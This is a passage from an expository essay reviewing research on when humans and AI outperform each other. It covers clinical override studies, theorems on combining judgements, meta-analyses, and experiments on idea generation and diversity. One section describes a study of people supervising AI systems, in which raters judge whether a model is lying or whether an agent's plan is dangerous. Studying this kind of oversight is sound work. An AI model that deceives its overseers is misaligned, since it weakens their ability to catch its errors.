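Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this rule for yes-or-no judgements. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, the pair gives that answer. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair beats both if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person is more accurate, the pair beats both if and only if the person is right more than half the time when switching to the machine's answer.

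The paper checks the result against seven sets of clinical data. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's counts, covers the cases in which the AI contradicted a doctor's first answer and the doctor kept that answer.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors' overrides that were right |
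|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed tissue | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In each of the first four studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors working with it. The AI was also better than the doctors alone, and fewer than half of the doctors' overrides were right. In each of the last three studies, the doctors alone were better than the AI, and the two together did better than either. Working with the AI made the doctors more accurate in all seven studies.

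Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts do not establish that. A more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes to find, so a larger share of overrides will be wrong even if doctors behave as they did before. This happened to the person in the example when her machine improved. The evidence about real machines is also limited, because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

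The assumption that a pair always follows a shared answer did not hold in the X-ray study. In 10 of 288 readings, the doctor and the AI were both wrong at first but the doctor's final answer was right. In 16, both were right at first but the final answer was wrong. Reconsidering can therefore correct errors that choosing between the two first answers could not, but it can also replace correct answers on which both agreed.

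### Why two good judges are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even partners who know how far to trust themselves cannot always combine their judgements safely.

They assume that each partner is calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time. A rule for combining judgements takes the partners' probabilities and returns yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner on any set of cases. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same partner each time, except perhaps when another partner is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two will therefore do worse than both on some possible set of cases.

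In a made-up example of how this can happen, a doctor and a machine each estimate the chance of illness for the same 200 patients.

| Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 80 | 40 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of being ill, and 80 of them are. The doctor gives the other 100 a 40 per cent chance, and 40 of them are. The same is true of the machine. If each calls a patient ill whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent, each is right about 140 of the 200 patients, or 70 per cent.

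If the pair settles disagreements by following whoever is more confident, it gets all 40 disputed patients wrong. An estimate of 80 per cent is further from an even chance than one of 40 per cent, so the pair calls all 40 ill, when all are healthy. It is right about only 120 patients, or 60 per cent. Averaging the two estimates leads to the same mistakes, because it gives each disputed patient a 60 per cent chance of being ill.

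Someone with records of past disagreements between the doctor and the machine would know that the disputed patients are healthy. She would diagnose 160 patients correctly, or 80 per cent, which is better than either partner alone. The improvement comes from knowing how the partners' errors are related, which she could not learn from either one's track record alone.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judgements succeeds. One is that the partners err independently. Three advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, are right 89.6 per cent of the time by majority vote. But nobody can guarantee that people and machines err independently, because the machines learned from people's writing and both look at the same evidence. The other condition is that there is a record of who turned out to be right when the partners disagreed. The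 exception for certainty also suggests an arrangement in which one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious blunders.

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not imply that partnerships usually fail. A rule that would do badly in some hypothetical hospital may do well in a real one, but someone has to check this on cases with known answers.

### The range in which the pair wins

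The theorem applies to the partners as they are at one moment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as the machine improves.

In the model, a person and a machine try to estimate a quantity that neither can observe, such as how advanced a disease is. There are many small, equally informative clues to it. The person and the machine each have some of the clues, and a better machine has more. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person also has.

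A perfect reasoner would know exactly which clues she shared with the machine. Its advice would never make her judgments worse, and she would beat the machine whenever she had a clue it lacked. The person in the model makes one error, which economists call correlation neglect. She treats the machine's advice as if it rested on entirely separate evidence. If her judgment and the machine's advice both rely on the same shadow on a scan, she counts the shadow twice.

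Let *p* stand for what everyone knows at the start, *h* for the person's clues, *m* for the machine's clues and λ for the overlap. The expected error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *m*) for the machine alone. For the person with the machine it is 1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*. The first term is the error she would make if the two had no clues in common, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

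These formulas give two thresholds for the value of the machine's clues. Below the lower one, the machine adds so little new information that double-counting makes the person worse than she was alone. Above the upper one, the machine is so good that her double-counting makes the pair worse than the machine alone. The pair beats both partners only between the two thresholds. The table gives the thresholds as multiples of the value of the person's own clues, when those clues are worth as much as what everyone knows at the start (*p* = *h* = 1).

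| Share of the machine's clues that the person already has | The machine starts to help her at | The machine does better without her above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any level | 2.56 |
| 50% | any level | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | no range | no range |

When the overlap is small, the machine can have up to two and a half times the person's evidence before including her makes the result worse. At 70 per cent overlap, the pair does better than either alone only when the two are almost equally well informed. From 75 per cent upwards, the pair never does better, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone as the machine's share of the evidence grows.

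Isaacson's "indefinitely" could still hold in this model if the person stopped double-counting and kept some clue that the machine never gets, or if the two had no clues in common. Even then, her contribution would shrink as the machine gained clues. With no overlap, a machine with ten times the person's clues has an expected error of 1/11, and her help lowers it to 1/12, a drop of about 8 per cent. If the machine has a hundred times her clues, her help lowers the error by about 1 per cent.

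Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as machines improve, because a better machine draws more clues from the same pool, and the person already has a fixed share of that pool. This is reasonable while the pool stays the same, but it fails if engineers give the machine new sources, such as a camera in the consulting room, which may include clues that only the doctor had. The model also assumes that the person's bad habit doesn't change. People who learned to ask what the machine had already taken into account would raise the upper threshold.

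### What a hundred experiments found

The theory leaves open how often real pairs succeed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gave the first broad answer. It reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same task. Of 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments with 370 comparisons.

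The experiments measured different things, so the researchers converted the results to a common unit, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It includes a small adjustment for experiments with few participants. If unaided people average 70 on a test and the standard deviation is 10, a *g* of 0.5 means people with AI average 75.

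People with AI did much better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.64. On the imaginary test, this would lift the average from 70 to 76.4. But the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an average *g* of −0.23 (margin of error −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experiments showed human augmentation but no synergy.

The average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

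In one of the experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. Both tasks used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and people with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI were right 90 per cent of the time.

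Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggested in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that the partner who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing whom to trust on it. That would explain the birds and the reviews, but there is a simpler possibility. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, and people tend to stay near their own answers. If they are the better partner, this loses little accuracy, and any good advice they take makes the result better than either partner's alone. If they are the worse partner, they have to move most of the way to the machine's answers just to match it. The split may therefore owe as much to who made the final decision as to skill at judging whom to trust, and the experiments cannot separate the two because so few let the machine decide.

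Two findings were more hopeful for the partnership view. In the roughly 10 per cent of comparisons that involved making something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better than the better of the person and the machine alone, with a *g* of +0.19. There were only 34 such comparisons, so this advantage could easily be due to chance. The pairs did worse than the better of the two in the roughly 85 per cent of comparisons that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the gap between the two kinds of task probably was not due to chance. The pairs also came out slightly ahead when the person and the machine were given different parts of a task in advance, but only three experiments did this, too few to settle much.

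The results varied widely between experiments, and researchers, not employers, chose the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or a machine could not attempt alone, where partnership might be most valuable. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the loss, since journals that favoured success would have published too many synergies. The age of the experiments is a more serious limitation. Most used simple classifiers and predate the leading language models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

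### The same comparison with generative AI

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), that addresses whether newer AI makes a better partner. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents search for new papers, read them, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule.

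By 26 October the agents had drawn 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners (*g* = −0.35). The earlier figures were +0.64 and −0.23, so the pattern held with a different technology, different experiments and different readers. Given the margins of error, the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is too small to show that the pairs' disadvantage has grown.

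The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, those that also tested the AI by itself. These 54 may be unusual, and removing eight outlying experiments shrank the loss to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which often happens when disappointing small studies go unpublished.

The method is also open to doubt, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those about which full papers to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for another 30 papers. These results are encouraging, but they don't replace independent human checking.

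The agents accept only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes months or years, so many of the systems tested must have been well behind the best available in October 2026. This could bias the result in either direction, because a stronger machine makes fewer mistakes for people to correct but may also give clearer reasons, which would make its mistakes easier to correct.

### An experiment in which the pair won

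Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a clear gain in the everyday business task of deciding how much stock to order. A standard formula recommends an order based on past demand and delivery times. A language model can then adjust the recommendation to suit the product and the time of year.

In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each played three rounds of a stock-ordering game based on real sales data. In one round they saw only the formula's recommendation before placing their orders. In another they saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before making the final decision. In the third the model placed the orders, and participants could give it general guidance every four periods.

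The researchers scored each round on profit. Participants with only the formula averaged 0.466, and the language model with the formula but no person averaged 0.482. Participants who saw the model's advice and decided for themselves averaged 0.534. Taking the better of the first two results for each of the three products gives 0.484, which the participants with advice beat by about 10 per cent.

The participants caught things that the model missed. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and so recommended ordering too little. The model did not always notice this, whereas the participants ordered more. They also reacted faster to sudden jumps in demand, and they cut their orders for a blazer in summer and raised them as autumn approached. The model improved on the formula in exactly the same ways, so these skills are not uniquely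 human. The participants and the model did the same kind of reasoning but made somewhat different mistakes.

A group can gain on average even if no individual does. Weak players could have copied the model and strong players ignored it, so that the group beat both averages while nobody did better than their own best option, whether that was playing alone or leaving the game to the model. Each participant played a given product in only one way, so the researchers could not check for individual gains directly, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained. If 70 per cent of people would score below some level with their best option, and only 30 per cent of those who work with the model score below it, then at least 40 per cent must have gained from working with it. By this method, the minimum was between 30 and 60 per cent of participants, depending on the product.

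The result is less secure than it first appears. When the researchers compared the pairs with each individual's best option, the average gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three products and slightly negative for another. The participants "without AI" had the formula's help, which made the comparison a little harder for the pair and so counts in the pair's favour. The three language models in the researchers' wider tests were all small, fast versions of their makers' systems. Isaacson's claim is about "any" computer, and a stronger model might have noticed the missing deliveries.

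### An experiment in which most of the gain stayed out of reach

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the possible and actual gains from pairing a person with an AI. They collected 3,957 test items based on questions people face when supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. They recruited 416 paid raters online and took the most common answer among three raters for each item.

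The raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, was right on 65.3 per cent. Only the raters were right on 12.7 per cent of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent. Perfect routing, which gives each item to the raters or to Sonnet depending on which would get it right, would therefore have scored 78.0 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI did poorly, so the room for improvement is probably greater here than in most work.

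People also complemented an AI better than another AI did. On the held-out test items, perfect routing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached 74.9 per cent. Perfect routing between people and either model would have reached 78 or 79 per cent, because the two models' mistakes had more in common with each other than with people's.

Almost none of this gain materialised. The researchers tried to use signals such as the model's and the raters' stated confidence to predict whose answer to take on each item. They tested 260 combinations of task, signal and partner, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better partner because the signals were too weak. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's confidence scored 0.73 as a way to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and agreement among the raters scored 0.64.

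Giving the raters help from the AI did not solve the problem either. In one arrangement, the AI offered up to three possible answers, in random order, with a reason for each. In another, it split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The raters' overall accuracy stayed about the same in the first arrangement, at 61.7 per cent, and rose to 64.5 per cent in the second. But on the items the AI had got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36 to about 21 per cent in both arrangements.

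With help, the raters were right more often where the AI was already right, which adds nothing to the pair, and less often where it was wrong, which were the only cases where they could contribute. This is how people can perform better while the partnership does worse. The researchers did not assign raters to the arrangements in a way that proves the help caused the change, and the raters were not experts. But the drop was similar for two different kinds of help from two different models, so it is unlikely to be the result of one particular design.

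### What separates success from failure

Whether a pair beats its better member depends on more than how accurate each is alone. In both the stock-ordering game and the safety study, people working alone were slightly worse than the machine, by similar margins, but the pair beat the machine only in the game. The players had better evidence about when the machine was wrong, since they could see that an order had not arrived and how demand turned out after every decision. A rater judging whether a stranger's chatbot was lying had only a feeling of confidence to go on.

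The result also depends on what the person is allowed to change. Participants who gave the ordering model general guidance scored 0.464, while the model alone scored 0.482. This is probably because a general instruction affects good orders as well as bad ones, while someone who approves each order can leave the good ones alone. Isaacson's picture of people supplying the direction while computers carry out the work may therefore be a weaker partnership than checking individual decisions, at least on this task.

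Several researchers recommend asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's, so that they don't adopt its errors. This is sensible, since the safety study suggests that advice reduces the disagreement that makes a second opinion useful. But it is not enough, because all seven clinical studies above used this order and four of them still failed when the doctors then defended their own mistakes.

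Dividing the work between the person and the AI is more promising. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better against both baselines when each partner handled different parts of a task. This makes sense, since a person who leaves alone the parts the machine does well cannot make them worse. But the researchers call the finding exploratory. Experimenters may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide, and those tasks could have suited partnerships anyway. The division also has to follow real differences in ability, and it has to be redone when the machine improves.

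*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies these lessons to research. It recommends that a team of scientists and AI systems settle which of them has proved more competent at each task, which has information the other lacks, and when they should judge separately before comparing notes. If they still disagree, they may need a physical experiment to settle the question. Science has an advantage here over hiring or sentencing because experiments can often show who was right. A laboratory can therefore build up the record of past disputes that the no-free-lunch theorem shows is needed.

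Even a real gain may not justify the effort. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that researchers count a pair as a success if it beats both partners, however small the margin and whatever resources it uses. In the opening example, the person who raised the score from 90 to 91 had to consider 100 answers to get one more right. That effort is worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for product descriptions. They add that researchers can measure synergy only after they know the right answers. A scientist deciding today whether to overrule a machine can learn from such a measurement only how similar decisions went in the past.

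Few studies have measured whether a scientist and a machine together beat the better of the two at scientific discovery. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have strong incentives to build AI that works alone, and that experiments with human scientists are expensive. They rely on case studies instead. In one, a complexity theorist used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem that the theorist had never found time to publish. The model planned the paper and expanded the proofs, and the theorist supplied missing background and corrected a false assumption in one of the lemmas, the smaller results used in the proof.

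The paper needed the correction, but this one case does not show how often experts in this position make results worse by overruling a model that is right. It also does not show whether the model would have found the mistake if someone had simply told it to check the lemma again.

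## Generating, varying and choosing ideas

A person who corrects an AI is most useful when a question has one right answer. An inventor, however, can collect a hundred ideas and build only one, so the bad ideas do little harm. People can therefore also help by adding ideas the AI would not have produced, even if only one of them turns out to be the best.

### The best of many draws

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, treat each new idea as a random draw of unknown quality. They credit a 2010 paper by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich with showing that the best idea is better when there are more ideas, their average quality is higher and their quality varies more. Wide variation, which managers usually dislike because it means risk, helps here because the inventor keeps the good ideas and discards the bad ones.

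Similarity matters too. Ideas that resemble one another tend to be good or bad together, so a hundred of them search less ground than a hundred unrelated ones. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and that every pair of ideas in a pool has the same correlation, from 0 for unrelated ideas to 1 for ideas that always succeed or fail together. Then:

expected best = mean + spread × √(1 − correlation) × *m*(*n*)

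The spread is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of ideas, and *m*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because *m*(*n*) is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000, generating a hundred times as many ideas raises it by only about half.

The square root comes from splitting each idea's quality into a part shared by the whole pool and a part of its own. For example, a mistaken assumption behind the pool lowers the quality of every idea in it. Choosing among the ideas cannot change the shared part, which averages zero across pools, so the expected gain from choosing comes only from the ideas' own parts. With a correlation of 0.5, these parts have half the variance of total quality and therefore about 71 per cent of its standard deviation.

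A machine's ideas can be better than people's on average even when its best idea is worse. In an invented example, people produce 100 unrelated ideas whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the expected quality of their best idea is 2.51. The machine also produces 100 ideas, with a higher mean of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between ideas. The expected quality of its best idea is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.71 × 2.51, or 1.92.

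People lead only because the machine's ideas resemble one another. If those ideas were unrelated, 100 of them would also have an expected best of 2.51. The machine can make up for the similarity by generating more ideas. It draws level at roughly 3,000, and 10,000 have an expected best of 2.68. If each machine idea costs a fraction of a cent, someone can erase the people's lead cheaply by generating more.

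This compares people with machines, while the Licklider test compares a machine alone with a machine and people together. Suppose someone adds people's 100 ideas to the machine's 10,000, the two sets are unrelated, and she always recognises the best idea. The expected best rises from 2.68 to about 2.9. People alone would have done worse than the machine, but their ideas still improve the result. With a million ideas, the machine alone reaches 3.25, and the same 100 human ideas add less than 0.1. In this model, people's ideas always add something, but they add less as the machine produces more.

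### When the judge makes mistakes

In practice nobody always recognises the best idea. Suppose a judge's score for each idea is its true quality plus a random error, and she picks the idea with the highest score. Some ideas will score highly because they are good and others because she misjudged them. Let *s* be the part of the spread that she can search, which is the spread × √(1 − correlation), and let *e* be the spread of her errors. The expected quality of her choice is:

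mean + *s* × *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²) × *m*(*n*)

The new factor, *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²), is 1 for a perfect judge and falls towards 0 as the judge's errors grow. It falls faster for the machine's pool, because the machine's ideas are closer in quality and so harder to rank.

| Spread of the judge's errors | 100 ideas from people | 100 ideas from the machine | 10,000 ideas from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
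| 0 | 2.51 | 1.92 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

When the judge's errors have a spread of 1, the people's 100 ideas again beat the machine's 10,000. When the errors have a spread of 3, the judge is choosing almost at random, and the machine wins because its ideas are better on average. The machine's larger but less varied set of ideas therefore wins only if the judge is very good or very bad.

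Good judgement also matters more when there are more ideas to judge. Removing errors with a spread of 1 improves the choice by 0.72 when the machine supplies 100 ideas and by 1.11 when it supplies 10,000. A good judge therefore complements a machine that generates many ideas, although checking 10,000 ideas takes time and can become a bottleneck. The formula applies whether the judge is a person or a machine.

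### Product ideas from students and from GPT-4

Terwiesch and colleagues directly compared the best ideas from students and GPT-4. In 2021, before most people had used a language model, 50 MBA students thought up products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write 200 more, half of them after it had seen six successful ideas from earlier classes. Each idea received about 20 ratings from college-age Americans, who said how likely they would be to buy the product. The study did not test ideas that students and GPT-4 had produced together.

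The students' ideas had an average purchase probability of 40.4 per cent. GPT-4's averaged 46.4 per cent without examples and 49.3 per cent with them. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Having a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their ratings, so better sales writing doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage.

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students' ideas. The researchers measured this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.22 between pairs of student ideas and at least 0.41 between pairs of GPT-4 ideas. Rewriting all the ideas in one style left at least 80 per cent of this gap, so most of it came from the ideas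 rather than the wording.

GPT-4's best ideas were still better than the students' despite this similarity, and the formula helps to explain why. Whatever the ideas in a pool share raises or lowers their quality together, so the spread of quality within the pool already reflects only the differences a judge can choose between. That spread was about the same for GPT-4 and the students, and GPT-4's average was higher, so its best idea should have been better. Cosine similarity measures how alike ideas are in subject, and two ideas for desk organisers can still differ greatly in quality.

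Some of the variety in the students' ideas was also unhelpful, because the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. But people rated the students' ideas as more novel, by about four percentage points. Of the 400 ideas, half of those above the median for both novelty and purchase intent came from students, so an inventor who used only GPT-4's ideas would have missed that half.

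### Writers and product developers who used AI

The best-known experiment on AI and variety is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). People wrote short stories, some after getting ideas from a language model, but there was no AI-alone condition. The 600 readers gave 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. They rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gain was largest for the less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another.

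That second finding depends on embeddings, which can mislead. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and found that some embedding models rated the longer versions as much more alike, although their subjects had not changed. Liu had earlier reported that conservative Reddit users began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu traced about 80 per cent of that effect to changes in comment length.

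Doshi and Hauser's result held up better. By their measure, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were 0.56 standard deviations more similar to the other stories in their group. Liu and Shu repeated the analysis with three embedding models and found effects of 0.29 to 0.50. A common correction reversed the sign, but they traced the reversal to one step in the correction, and the effect returned when they used a measure without that step. Doshi and Hauser also assigned writers to groups at random, which avoids many of the problems with comparing texts from different years.

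*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which 776 professionals (791 in the published version) worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Orrell, in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, reports that AI improved the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it.

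The experiment shows augmentation and also substitution, because the AI helped a person as much as a second professional did. The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it cannot show whether the company needed the remaining professional.

### What the pooled studies leave out

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone was about as creative as people alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.05). People with AI were somewhat more creative than people without it (*g* = +0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86).

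The first figure is less reliable than it looks, because 52 of the 100 comparisons behind it come from a single paper and a standard correction for missing studies moves the average to +0.36 in favour of AI. It also combines very different models and tasks. GPT-4 did better than people by about 0.50. AI did much better than people at listing unusual uses for everyday objects and much worse at creative writing. The figure for diversity comes from only six comparisons in four studies, though it stays clearly negative whichever one is left out.

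The overall figure for people working with AI combines uneven results that should worry defenders of partnership. The older GPT-3.5 raised people's creativity by 0.59, while the stronger GPT-4 raised it by only 0.09, which may be no gain at all. Laypeople gained 0.65, while academics and business people had no measurable gain. These comparisons are between different studies, so differences in participants or tasks may explain the gaps. But if people and AI worked better together as models improved, the gains should have grown.

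Holzner and colleagues conclude that AI can support human creativity "rather than replace" it, but their results cannot establish this because they never pooled comparisons between people using AI and AI alone. They cite a study of everyday creative problems in which adding human input to ChatGPT's output brought no significant improvement. The closest pooled evidence comes from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found a small and uncertain advantage for people working with AI on creation tasks.

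### Theories from scientists and from AI

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models. Each participant and model named the features of an academic paper, such as the share of its authors who are women, that best predict whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. They also said whether each feature made such discussion more or less likely, and wrote a theory to explain why. The experiment tested AI alone but had no condition in which people worked with AI.

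The researchers scored each contributor's predictions, and each group's pooled predictions, by how closely they agreed with patterns that machine-learning methods had found in the papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected from guessing.

| What contributors had to predict | Average person | Average AI | People pooled | AIs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
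| Gender inequality, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Racial inequality, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender inequality, pairs of features | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The average AI predicted as well as the average person or better. Pooling predictions helped people more than AIs, and pooled human predictions were more accurate on single features, though only the lead on racial inequality was statistically significant. People still led when the crowds were the same size. Pooling works by letting errors cancel out, whereas the other method keeps only the best idea, but both depend on contributors not all being wrong in the same way. On average, people's predictions were 86 per cent more varied than the AIs'.

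Human theories were also about 2.2 times as far apart as AI theories when measured with embeddings. Some of this gap may come from length, since the AIs' explanations were two to three times as long, and Liu and Shu found that longer texts can look more alike. The result on the variety of predictions doesn't depend on embeddings, so it is more reliable.

The experiment also shows how a judge can go wrong. Two senior academics rated a random selection of the theories without knowing who had written them, and an AI rated them all. The raters preferred the AIs' theories, and the human and AI ratings correlated closely (0.82). But the AI rater gave higher scores to theories with more causal steps, which did not predict the data any better. The human raters probably favored these theories too.

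A taste for elaborate theories is a worse problem than the random errors in the formula because it systematically favours whoever elaborates most, which here was the AIs. A laboratory that picked the highest-rated theory would usually have picked an AI's. Asking a second judge with the same taste would not have helped, but testing the predictions against data would have.

After seeing the results, the AIs rewrote their theories 42 per cent more than people did, on the researchers' measure. But people rewrote more when their predictions had been worse, while the amount the AIs rewrote was almost unrelated to how wrong they had been. Li and colleagues suggest that several people with one strong AI might beat a team of people, a team of AIs, or one person with many AIs. The idea fits their results, but nobody in the study worked in such a team. This is also a single study of one topic, and its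 fixed format may have suited the models.

### Individual gains and a narrower field

The best-of-*n* model also shows how a field can lose even when each of its members gains. Suppose 100 laboratories work on the same problem and each produces one idea. If they work independently, and the quality of their ideas has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the expected quality of the best idea is 2.51. If they all adopt the machine from the earlier example, each laboratory's idea improves by 0.5 on average, so each has a good reason to adopt it. But the ideas are now correlated, and the expected best falls to 1.92, which leaves society worse off if it needs only one good solution.

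*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Using a language model trained to recognise papers that used AI methods, the researchers identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and first led a research project 1.37 years earlier.

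The researchers measured the range of topics by embedding the papers and calculating how wide an area a sample covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than samples of other papers, and AI papers were narrower in more than 70 per cent of subfields. Scientists' follow-on engagement with one another's work was 22 per cent lower. Funding and the earlier prominence of topics did not explain where scientists used AI, but the amount of data did, and scientists apparently favoured topics with the most data.

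This study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. It does not show that AI has narrowed science as a whole, as readers often assume, because so few papers used AI that the rest of science may have been as broad as ever. The study is also observational, so more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, although the advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Most of the AI methods in the study predate language models, so the results are weak evidence about scientists who ask a chatbot for hypotheses. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews this and other work and calls the evidence on creativity mixed.

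The study suggests that people could work on questions where there is little data. However, teams that use AI may have fewer people to do this work. They had 1.33 fewer members on average than teams that did not, and most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team rather than 2.89.

### Can machines supply their own variety?

Defenders of AI alone can argue that its ideas are similar because of how people use the models, and that this is easy to fix. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several fixes on their product task, measuring diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so higher values mean more diverse ideas.

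| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random characters to imagine | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain request | 0.585 |
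| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea at a time in separate sessions | 0.452 |

Several fixes nearly closed the gap, and the difference between the students and the four pooled models could be due to chance. Some obvious fixes backfired. Making the ideas bolder gave many of them the same feature, often a scent. Generating ideas in separate sessions made them more alike, probably because the model could not see what it had already suggested.

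The row about students' problems matters most for partnership, because having people find problems and a model solve them is close to what Licklider proposed. This approach increased variety, but random characters, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, increased it slightly more, and a program can generate those. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also recommends using such characters when people develop ideas with AI.

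The researchers measured only diversity for these fixes and did not ask anyone whether they would buy the products. Nobody knows whether the extra variety made the best idea better, which is the reason for wanting variety.

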